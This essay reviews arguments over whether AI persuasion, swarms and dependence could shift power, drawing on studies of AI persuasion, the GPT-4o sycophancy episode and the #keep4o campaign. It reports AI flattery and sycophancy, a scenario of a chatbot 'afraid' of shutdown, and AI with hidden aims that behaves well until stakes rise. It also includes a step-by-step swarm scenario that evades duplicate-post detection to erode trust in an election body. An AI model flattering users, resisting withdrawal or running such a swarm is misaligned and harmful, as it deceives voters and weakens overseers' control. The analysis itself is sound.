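She claims only that this could happen. She told Qureshi that she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond the systems that existed then. *Extreme power concentration* adds that confusing people would probably not be enough by itself. In both accounts, wealth and automation shift the power, while persuasion mainly keeps people from reacting.

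### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

A person or government with no control over the main AI suppliers could still use AI to make a minority opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that do this by posing as ordinary people online. Agents in such a swarm keep their identities and memories over time, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate across several platforms.

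The swarm's main product is synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement. For example, an operator who wanted people to distrust an electoral commission might proceed as follows:

1. The operator gives a few thousand AI personas the goal. They join groups for farmers, students, football fans and others, and learn how each group talks.
2. Each persona adapts the message to its group. The farmers hear about uncounted rural votes, and the students hear about long queues on campus. Because the wording and timing vary, software that looks for identical posts does not detect them.
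3. The personas like and support each other's posts, and the platform's ranking system shows the popular posts to more people.
4. Real users see the same doubt in groups that normally disagree about everything. They take this as independent evidence and some repeat it, so the agreement becomes partly real.
5. The agents measure which versions worked, spread those and try again.

As in the story of the politician's aide, the voices seem independent but have a single source. If doubts about the electoral commission grew strong enough, the public might accept a government's decision to postpone an election or to reject the result.

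Human operators have run similar campaigns with limited success. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large one on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes some of the limits on such campaigns, including the cost of staff and the slow pace of testing new messages. But the Russian campaign also failed to reach most users, and a swarm would have to solve that problem by infiltrating communities, which is harder than writing more posts. Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms to depend on how platforms rank posts and whether platforms have an incentive to remove fake accounts.

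Governments and parties are already major sources of disinformation, and they could use swarms too, so swarms would not necessarily spread power just because even a small group could run one. Swarms could also help established figures who never use them. If AI posts filled people's feeds, users and ranking systems might rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Celebrities, politicians and large brands would then get more of the attention, and ordinary people would get less.

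Honest groups might not be able to counter malicious swarms of AI agents with swarms of their own. Outrage and fear often spread further than careful argument, and an honest group would not want to invent people or deceive anyone, so its agents would lack the methods that make a malicious swarm effective. Platforms could look for signs of coordination between accounts, though the swarms' operators would adapt.

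### Could cheap persuasion spread power instead?

Cheap AI persuasion could also help people who have little power now. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that small charities and grassroots activists could use it to compete with richer rivals. The side with the weakest human advocates would gain the most from equal access. In the experiments, ordinary people changed attitudes by 4.7 pp and elite debaters by 8.3 pp. If a residents' group relied on volunteers as persuasive as the ordinary people while a developer hired the debaters, the group's chance of winning under the contest formula would be 36% with r at 1 and 15% with r at 3. If both sides used the same AI, it would be 50% in either case.

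Schroeder and colleagues suggest that openly labelled AI tools could also help people take part in politics if they lack time or do not speak the main language well. AI campaigns could leave citizens better informed too, because the most persuasive models in the experiments gave people a lot of information. That depends on whether the information is more accurate than the campaigning it replaces, some of which is already misleading. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were much less accurate.

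Even when both sides are equally skilled, however, the side with more money can reach more people. If the developer could pay for ten times as many conversations as the residents, and strength were measured by total effect, the residents' chance would fall from 50% to about 9% with r at 1. AI could also reduce this gap if the residents had been short of volunteers and could now hold as many conversations as they needed. But people in the town may be willing to have only a limited number of conversations, and the developer could still afford to reach them first. The residents would also need a supplier willing to let its model argue their case.

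## The case that power could shift without anyone seeking it

When advertisers moved online, many towns lost the reporters who covered council meetings, though nobody had set out to weaken local newspapers. Some writers expect AI to shift power in a similar way, with people losing influence through many separate decisions that each seem sensible to whoever makes them. They think this would happen even if every AI system followed its instructions and nobody sought power.

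### Ideologies with better tools

In 2020, Kokotajlo started from persuasion tools that already existed in weak form. Advertisers and political campaigns tested messages on sample audiences, and recommendation algorithms chose much of what people read. He expected these tools to improve and chatbots with millions of daily users to become persuasion tools too. He also imagined a "coach" that would read a conversation and advise one person on how to win over the other. Such tools could learn from millions of earlier conversations with similar people, which no human persuader has been able to do.

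Kokotajlo thought the most important effect would be on ideologies, broadly defined to include religions. Each would use persuasion tools to keep its members and recruit outsiders. If all had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. But larger ideologies have more money and data, so they could build better tools, and the tools would improve with use. He therefore expected fewer, more powerful ideologies, with fewer internal splits.

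Small advantages could matter because they compound. Suppose two movements start out equal, and better tools let one gain 10% on the other each year. After ten years it would be about 2.6 times as large. Growth like this could divide the public into a few rigid camps even if the members of each movement wanted only to spread their beliefs. Even with the same number of camps, if people found it harder to leave them, public argument would change fewer minds and governments would be slower to correct their mistakes.

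Kokotajlo called all this speculation. He expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve, with public reasoning getting worse but not massively so. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. Even a small decline in reasoning worried him, because he thought it would make society slightly worse at handling everything else, including the risk of war and the dangers of AI.

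He also considered a more hopeful possibility, that true claims would prevail more often if every side could make its best case. He thought this unlikely because two decades of the internet did not seem to have had that effect. This evidence is thin because it rests on his impression that public reasoning had declined, and many other things changed over the same period.

### Harm from systems that do as they are told

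Barnes (2021) suggests that an AI companion or assistant could have a large effect on people without being unusually persuasive. Friends and partners probably influence people much more than strangers do, but their time is limited, and an AI's is not. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that AI persuasion would be powerful. The evidence that existing methods of persuasion worked was mixed, and evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, at least in short encounters with strangers they have no reason to trust.

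One of her benchmarks was a companion that about half of users would feel emotionally attached to after some months. It would influence their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Another was an assistant that was reliably right about everyday matters. Its users would come to trust it on questions they could not check, let it summarise the news and find it hard to switch to another product. It would have no plan, but its influence would be much the same as that of the trusted adviser in the story of the politician's aide.

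Barnes thought such systems could do harm even if developers solved alignment in the narrow sense that no system pursued hidden aims of its own. Developers would still have to decide what to reward. They can easily ask raters whether an explanation convinced them, but they need experts to check whether it was correct, and even experts may not know the answers to moral or philosophical questions. A system trained on customers' reactions could therefore learn to repeat their existing opinions in better words.

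People also want to pass on their beliefs. Parents who choose an AI tutor that shares their faith are not seeking power over anyone else. But if such tutors were very effective, other parents would have more reason to fear them and keep their own children away from outside ideas. At the extreme, Barnes imagined isolated communities that could no longer cooperate, or stable authoritarian rule. Careful efforts to make AI truthful could cause a milder version of the problem by entrenching today's mistaken assumptions.

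She was unsure about much of this and called her probabilities for the technology "very made-up numbers". She guessed that the threat was perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from more standard alignment failures. She was also not certain that persuasion was a separate threat, since it might be one example of the alignment problem or just part of the background. In her view, many earlier alarms about declining public reasoning had been wrong, so this one needed stronger evidence than usual.

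### How training can select for influence

Developers often choose between versions of a model with an A/B test, in which they give different versions to different users and compare the reactions. If users prefer a version that flatters them, the developers may keep it even though no one asked for flattery. Rewarding a model during training for users' approval has a similar effect.

OpenAI made this mistake on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal. Some testers had thought the model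 seemed slightly "off", but the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good results in A/B tests persuaded the company to release it anyway. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

Users' approval may favour responses that weaken their own judgement as well as ones that flatter them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's theory of persecution. In others, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the answers almost word for word. A few, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me", later regretted this.

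Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind more favorably than average. Even a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier ones. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers could usually see only the potential for harm, not whether any followed. The rate of moderate and severe cases seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings.

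These findings show that approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about power, because a chatbot that tells people what they already think does not obviously control them. The link to power is stronger when companies select for engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. A company that keeps whichever version brings users back most often will tend to end up with one that is hard to give up. Some users may return because the advice is good and others because they are lonely, and the company cannot tell which from return visits alone.

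### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

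Some users were attached to GPT-4o as they might be to a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed this kind of attachment, and 13% came from people who had built the model into their work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. Only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

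In 2021, Barnes described a similar pessimistic scenario, in which companies facing regulation used companion chatbots to win public sympathy for an AI that was "afraid" of being shut down. GPT-4o's users, by contrast, organised themselves to oppose the company. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its removal, which would make attachment a safety problem.

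The campaign shows that an AI model can gain determined defenders without anyone planning it, and that their protests can change a company's decision. That could matter if a developer needed to withdraw a popular model because it was dangerous. Withdrawal may also be incomplete. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users making their own substitutes. By October 2026, eight months after the retirement, supporters were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

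The GPT-4o episode does not show that OpenAI lost control of anything. The company chose to bring the model back, which pleased paying customers, and chose to retire it six months later despite larger protests. By then only 0.1% of users selected GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The posts Lai studied came from just 381 accounts, and the 6,270 accounts in Wu's study posted an average of about ten times each. Many of their complaints were ones customers might make about any product they had paid for. A hospital or tax office that had built its work around one model might have much more leverage over the supplier and much more to lose.

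### Small slants at a large scale

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than 800 million later that year, according to a figure Sharma and colleagues cite. Many of these people want help with code or spreadsheets, so the totals overstate how many rely on AI for their beliefs. But personal use has grown. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's statement after the flattery episode that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. Others treat chatbots as friends or partners, and British members of parliament appear to use them to help write speeches.

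People can rely on a tool without losing power to it. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill, but still decides where to go. Sharma and colleagues count reliance as a loss only when it distorts what people believe or separates their decisions from their own values.

A slight bias in an assistant could still matter because so many people would be exposed to it. For example, a million people might each ask for advice before a referendum and get answers that move them a little towards the same side.

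| Who gives the advice | Typical size of each slant | Typical shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A million different people with independent slants | 5 points | 0.005 points |
| Three equally popular assistants with independent slants | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| Three assistants with the same slant | 1 point | 1 point |

A million independent slants almost cancel out, even when each is large. The slants of three assistants cancel much less, and a shared slant does not cancel at all. A one-point shift would not matter in most votes, but it would turn a 49.6% defeat into a 50.6% victory. Real human slants cancel less than the first row suggests, because people read the same newspapers and copy their neighbours.

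Conversation between people could amplify a shared slant. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) reviews experiments in which large groups had to invent categories for unfamiliar things. Weak shared biases pulled whole groups towards predictable answers, even though individuals thought quite differently. These were human biases, and a slant that people pick up from an assistant may not spread the same way.

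It is also unclear how much today's assistants have in common. They differ on party politics, with Grok leaning conservative and Mistral liberal, so some of their influence should cancel out. A shared slant is more likely to come from what their developers have in common, such as similar training text, rewards for pleasing users and an interest in people thinking well of AI. That slant would be hard to detect, because a user who compared two assistants would find that they agreed.

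### What institutions need from people

AI could also reduce people's influence without changing their opinions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen across the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and thought. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that it would not require AI systems to scheme or seek power.

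People control institutions partly by choosing how to vote and what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need their work, attention and taxes, much as Gene Sharp argued that rulers need their subjects' cooperation. If AI did the work and supplied the revenue, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if every law and election stayed the same. Competition would push institutions to replace people with AI, since a company that kept slower and more expensive human staff could lose its customers to one that didn't.

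Losses in one part of society could cause losses in another, as in this invented example:

1. A newspaper replaces most of its reporters with AI because its rivals have cut their costs that way. The AI picks the stories that hold readers longest, and few staff are left to insist on a dull but important one about wages.
2. Readers hear little about how automation is affecting pay, so other industries automate without much opposition. Households earn a smaller share of the country's income.
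3. The government now gets more of its tax from AI companies and less from wages. Ministers who want to pay for hospitals have good reason to help those companies grow, and they relax the rules on automation.
4. The newspaper automates further. AI companies have become its largest advertisers, so it depends less on its readers and has less reason to investigate the change.

The editor wants to save the newspaper and the ministers want to fund hospitals. Neither wants citizens to lose influence. Normally people can use one institution to correct another, such as by voting for a government that will regulate companies or by reading journalists who expose the government. Kulveit and colleagues fear that these checks will fail if all these institutions come to need people less at the same time, and that the loss of influence could become effectively permanent.

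Control could end up with the people who own the AI systems. But competition might force those owners to follow whatever their AI recommended, which would leave the systems, or nobody, in charge. Ordinary people would lose influence in all of these outcomes, though only some of them are power concentration in the usual sense.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how the process might begin. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If people in the most successful teams simply adopt the AI's judgements, important work could drift away from human values while humans still hold the jobs.

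The argument assumes that people are served by institutions largely because the institutions need them, which is only partly true. Many countries support pensioners and severely disabled people whose labour they do not need, because those people can vote, have relatives who care about them and have a moral claim that others accept. These protections might survive automation, but they have never had to support most of a population at once.

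### Would people notice and reverse it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They leave out that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a trend may stall, reverse or go differently in different countries. He does not expect this to be peaceful, and thinks that just expecting very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. His historical examples, which he offers as illustrations, make a smooth and unopposed decline look unlikely, but they don't show that opposition would succeed in time.

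The history of GPT-4o gives his objection some support. Users complained about the flattering update almost at once, and they organised against the model's removal within hours. But both changes were sudden. Lai argues that losing the choice was a major reason users' private disappointment became a protest about rights, and a slow drift might never take away a choice on any particular day.

Correction could also be too slow if AI made everything else faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that institutions usually learn by trial and error over years or decades. If technology advanced ten times faster but people worked no faster, it would be as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

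Defenders of the gradual scenarios can also reply that people may depend on AI to detect the drift. Wu's study of the campaign for GPT-4o used a related model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts. There is no sign that this distorted the results, and the two people who classified Lai's smaller sample by hand also found a lot of attachment. Such checks will become rarer if researchers stop classifying by hand. Journalists could provide another check, but Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that economic trends threaten already weak sources of trustworthy information.

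Dependence on AI would hide a problem only if the system checking for it had the same fault, or if nobody independently checked that system's work. People could keep some measures separate from AI, such as paper ballots, wage records and research samples that humans classify. Dependence is therefore more likely to hide a slow change in beliefs, where there may be no agreed standard to compare against, than falling wages, which people would notice in their bank accounts. But people who noticed a problem could not always correct it. A strike, for example, would achieve little once AI could do the strikers' jobs.

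## The case that better persuasion and coordination do not bring power

The cases so far all rest on the assumption that an advantage in persuasion or coordination can change who holds power. Sceptics doubt this, though many accept that AI is persuasive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and expects several bottlenecks to limit what it can achieve.

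Sceptics make four separate arguments: people resist persuasion on issues that matter to them, most messages never get their attention, power depends on things that talk alone cannot provide, and nobody can plan far ahead in politics or business.

### People are hard to move on what matters to them

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than they seem. Listeners discount claims that don't fit what they already believe. They also judge whether the speaker's reasons are good, whether the speaker is likely to know, and whether the speaker's interests match their own. A farmer who has drunk from her well for years will doubt a stranger who says it is poisoned, especially if he sells water filters. On Mercier's account, the false beliefs that spread widely are mostly ones that do believers little harm, such as conspiracy theories,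 which many people repeat but few act on.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think existing tests provide little evidence on this, because participants either had nothing to lose or were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues has the same weakness because, as Linch points out, it involved only fractions of a pound.

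*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their prediction baseless. It cites people, including a fourteen-year-old, who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. These deaths are a serious reason to worry about vulnerable users, but they do not show how much the chatbots contributed or whether AI is better than a trained human at getting people to act against their own interests.

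Experiments on how people treat AI challenge Mercier more directly. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their view. Some participants thought they were talking to another human. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. Many saw little point in arguing with an AI because they thought its position was fixed. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it.

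So people may be less vigilant with a machine. The effect shrank when Tomaino and a colleague told participants that the AI could change its mind, or gave them the goal of persuading it. It disappeared when participants couldn't reply to the messages. The studies are weaker evidence on Mercier's main claim, because most people have little at stake in choosing when to exercise. Someone whose job or savings were at risk would have a stronger reason to argue.

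Binder (2026) suggests in *Persuasion as Market Making* that an AI could avoid resistance altogether by proposing actions that benefit both itself and the person it is persuading. People are easiest to persuade when an action really is in their interests, because the persuader can then show them true evidence. An AI could become superhumanly good at finding such actions, much as a share dealer profits by making trades that suit buyers and sellers.

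Deals like this could still shift power. If a buyer offers a thousand small shareholders a good price, each may be right to sell, but the buyer ends up controlling the company. The shareholders' vigilance would not help, because nobody has deceived them. Mercier's argument is therefore good evidence against the risk that an AI talks the public into giving up its savings or rights, but much weaker evidence against the risk that an AI makes many fair offers whose combined effect is harmful.

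### Attention is scarce

A persuader first needs someone to listen. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants sign up for a long conversation and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. Their willingness to take part also suggests that they do not hold their beliefs very strongly. A door-to-door canvasser, by contrast, has to keep people from closing the door before starting to argue.

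A simple formula shows why this matters:

change across all voters = share who listen × average change among those who listen

Tadepalli reports that in one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to an AI's text messages. The table combines that figure with the attitude changes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The 17% in the last row is hypothetical, to show what would happen if ordinary volunteers could get ten times as many people to listen.

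| Who contacts the voters | Share who listen | Change among listeners (pp) | Change across all voters (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.7% | 12.9 | 0.22 |
| Elite debaters | 1.7% | 8.3 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary volunteers | 17% | 4.7 | 0.80 |

The volunteers have almost four times as much effect as the AI, although each of their conversations is much less persuasive. Audiences can differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more, while AI was less than three times as persuasive as ordinary people. The table overstates the effect of all three, since it assumes that everyone who replies stays for a full conversation.

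The cost of reaching people also limits how cheap AI persuasion can be. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. AI makes messages almost free to produce, but reduces the total cost by only a quarter to a half.

This argument is strongest for an outsider who has a persuasive model but no audience. It is weaker for those who already have an audience, such as the owner of a popular assistant or news feed. Tadepalli excludes AI that controls what a platform recommends, because the experiments do not measure that kind of influence. If attention is what limits persuasion, whoever controls attention has more power, and a more persuasive model could add to it.

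A sceptic can answer that people open an assistant for their own purposes. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may switch products if the assistant keeps bringing up tax policy. This is a good reply to concerns about open campaigning, but it is less reassuring when users ask for political advice themselves.

### Trusted advisers

Both arguments are mostly about mass opinion. An official who asks a trusted adviser for advice is already paying attention. Vigilance may even help such an adviser, since a long record of useful advice is one of the things that, according to Mercier, listeners sensibly look for. If the official and the people around her all believed a false claim, the truth might not win out. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* notes that people have a poor record of changing their minds when many people they trust believe something.

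The sceptics' best answer draws on an essay from 2022. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, compare two ways for a company to use AI:

- An AI adviser suggests decisions and explains how each would improve something that people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share.
- An AI chief executive follows a long-term strategy that nobody else can understand. It is like a chess program that gives up its queen for reasons that only a huge tree of possible moves could explain. The company benefits only if everyone keeps following the strategy blindly.

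Barak and Edelman think that AI could be a useful adviser, but that sensible boards would not give it the blind trust it would need as a chief executive. Even human chief executives are hard to evaluate. They add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a very capable system could explain its reasoning to a much less capable listener. Leaders could also use other AI systems to check the advice.

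This works well for the product sold at a loss, because the company can watch its market share and change course, but badly for the politician whose AI accuses her aide, because there is no agreed measure of loyalty and the AI could explain its reasoning selectively. Many decisions about power are like the politician's, including whom to appoint and whom to treat as a threat. So Barak and Edelman's answer makes a trusted adviser much less dangerous on questions with measurable results, but not on decisions like these.

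### Power rests on money, law, offices and force

A speaker who persuades a general does not gain the general's power, which comes from a rank that the law recognises, a budget and soldiers who expect to follow orders. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important question about AI is how much power it has to modify its environment, rather than how intelligent it is. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. For example, if a court froze an AI's bank account, improving the model would not make the money any easier to spend.

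Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, uses political leaders to argue that intelligence and power are different. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and physicists do not run the world. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, even though inventors like him helped Britain build an empire.

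The critic in *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that intelligence may not be enough to gain power, but powerful people still try to get as much intelligence as they can, for example by hiring physicists. The critic adds that an AI with goals could also hire people and other AI systems.

Patel's argument is convincing about a lone schemer, but it is a much weaker case against persuasion and coordination bringing power. By his own account, power comes from the authority and trust to get many people to work together, and both skills help with that. One reader objected that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's social skill and pursue the same goals. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, which could concentrate a great deal of power in the firms' owners even if no AI outwitted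 anyone.

The argument is also weaker where people have already delegated authority to AI. A system that decides which benefit claims to pay, or which suspects the police should investigate, already uses the powers of a public office without needing to win one.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI would have to earn this authority by first performing reliably on less important decisions, and that a system without common sense would fail. A sceptic can add that delegated authority can be revoked. The benefits office can change the system's instructions or give the work back to its staff, and the law still holds the office responsible.

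*AI is Not Normal Technology* doubts that institutions will be so patient. It notes that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's most advanced model for "all lawful purposes", and that AI companies racing each other have a reason to tolerate errors. The Pentagon's request suggests that an institution may want broad use of a system before it has a long record in each role, though it does not show that the Pentagon would let a model make its decisions.

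An AI system with a good record could still have hidden aims, just as a trusted adviser could. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models sometimes behave deceptively, and regard this as an engineering problem that developers can deal with during development and use. Their answer works well for ordinary errors, because small tasks would reveal them. But if a system behaves well until the stakes are high, their answer depends on whether the benefits office still has staff who could take the work back.

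### The future is hard to predict

Barak and Edelman argue that politics and business are more like the weather than like chess. A chess program can plan far ahead because the rules are fixed and it can see the whole board. Better weather forecasters have a large advantage when predicting the next few days, but small errors grow until even the best forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb.

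Suppose errors in a political forecast double every week. A system that began with errors a thousand times smaller than a human expert's could forecast only about ten weeks further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. If its initial errors were a million times smaller, it would gain only about twenty weeks. Real politics has no fixed doubling time, but wherever errors compound like this, a much more capable system can forecast only a little further ahead.

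Barak and Edelman support this with data on men's scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests of cognitive ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of large companies 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average. The data suggest that people need other qualities to become leaders. But the tests did not measure persuasiveness, and human scores cannot show how much power an ability far beyond the human range would bring.

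Training is another obstacle in their account. If a system learns only from the final result, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps and about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. By 2022, this kind of training had succeeded mainly in games. AI has since become much better at long tasks such as writing software, but developers can test software as they go, while a ten-year political strategy offers few early results to learn from.

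Narayanan and Kapoor think human experts in geopolitical forecasting are already close to the "irreducible error", the limit beyond which nobody can improve a forecast. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, particularly teams using simple automated tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models already forecast better than the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind the best human forecasters. The institute's latest projection was that models would match those forecasters by mid-2027. That would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which would be refuted if models then kept improving well beyond the human level.

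The critic also doubts that anyone can recognise an irreducible limit before reaching it. Human methods of predicting protein structures levelled off at about 40% accuracy, but the AI system AlphaFold later reached about 90%. Proteins may be a poor guide to elections, because publishing a forecast can affect how people vote but not how a protein folds.

Even if Barak and Edelman are right about prediction, an AI could gain power without a long-term plan by reacting to events faster than its rivals and using whatever opportunities appeared. Barak and Edelman would answer that the rivals would have AI too. In their view, the fair comparison is between an AI that plans for itself and humans who use AI for shorter tasks, and they expect the AI that plans for itself to have little advantage. Their conclusion depends on the humans having comparable tools.

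People could also follow an AI's long-term plan without good reason. The plan probably would not be much better than a human one, because prediction has limits, but a board that had seen the AI succeed at everything else might still believe in it. Barak and Edelman address manipulation itself only with a comparison, saying that greater intelligence is little help in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. But a parent can usually get the toy by offering ice cream, which is closer to what Binder has in mind.

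### What would count against the sceptics

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages were changing many minds, the side that used them most should gain late support that the polls partly missed. He found no such pattern in the 2026 midterms. One election is a crude test, because polls can miss by several points for other reasons. Repeated gains of this kind would be strong evidence against the sceptics, especially if the candidates who made them began with little money or fame.

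The claim about self-interest would be hard to defend if AI were clearly better than trained humans at persuading ordinary people to give up something valuable, such as a large part of their savings. An experiment to test this would be unethical, but records of fraud might show it. Barak and Edelman's thought experiment could be tested with real companies. If companies run by AI did better over many years than companies with human leaders and equally good AI engineers, that would show that AI is good at long-term strategy.

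Sceptics expect institutions to be able to take back authority they delegate to AI systems. They would have to reconsider if a government or company tried to remove an AI system from an important role and could not. Elections and polls would not reveal such a failure, or that an adviser had changed one minister's mind.

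## Do AI systems out-persuade people in experiments?

In written conversations with paid volunteers, AI systems are now more persuasive than skilled people. The main reason seems to be that AI can produce more factual claims in the same time. This makes it harder to know how far the result applies to other settings.

### How the experiments work

Researchers first ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group talks to an AI that tries to persuade them, and another talks to a human with the same task. The control group talks to an AI about something neutral. Everyone then rates the statement again.

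Suppose the statement is that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. Average agreement rises from 40 to 54 among people who talk to the AI, and from 40 to 41 in the control group. The AI's effect is the difference between the two increases, 14 - 1 = 13 percentage points. Subtracting the control group's increase removes any change that would have happened anyway, for example because people thought harder the second time they were asked. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the conversations.

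A percentage point here is one point on the agreement scale, not a vote. An average shift of 13 points could mean that a few people changed their views a lot and most did not change theirs at all.

### From a draw to a clear lead

Early experiments found little difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But its search ended in May 2025, and the studies differed widely. Seven of their twelve comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already several generations old.

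*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), one of the newer studies in that collection, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. Both tried to talk people into particular answers to quiz questions. Claude persuaded more people, whether it was arguing for the right answer or a wrong one.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign videos and found that neither was consistently more persuasive. A finished advertisement may be harder to beat than a person typing replies, and the later contests with experts compared AI only with people typing.

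### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give the human persuaders the best possible chance. In three experiments on ten British policy questions, they matched each volunteer with an AI or a human, without saying which, for a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. They used six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, and instructed them to rely on facts and evidence.

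| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | £12 an hour and a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research, a vote on which issues to use, the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
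| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues, the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were about the top tenth of 1,154 members of the public who competed over three weeks. The debaters included four world champions. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, but the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because they were more used to speaking than typing.

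AI was especially effective with people who initially opposed a policy. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

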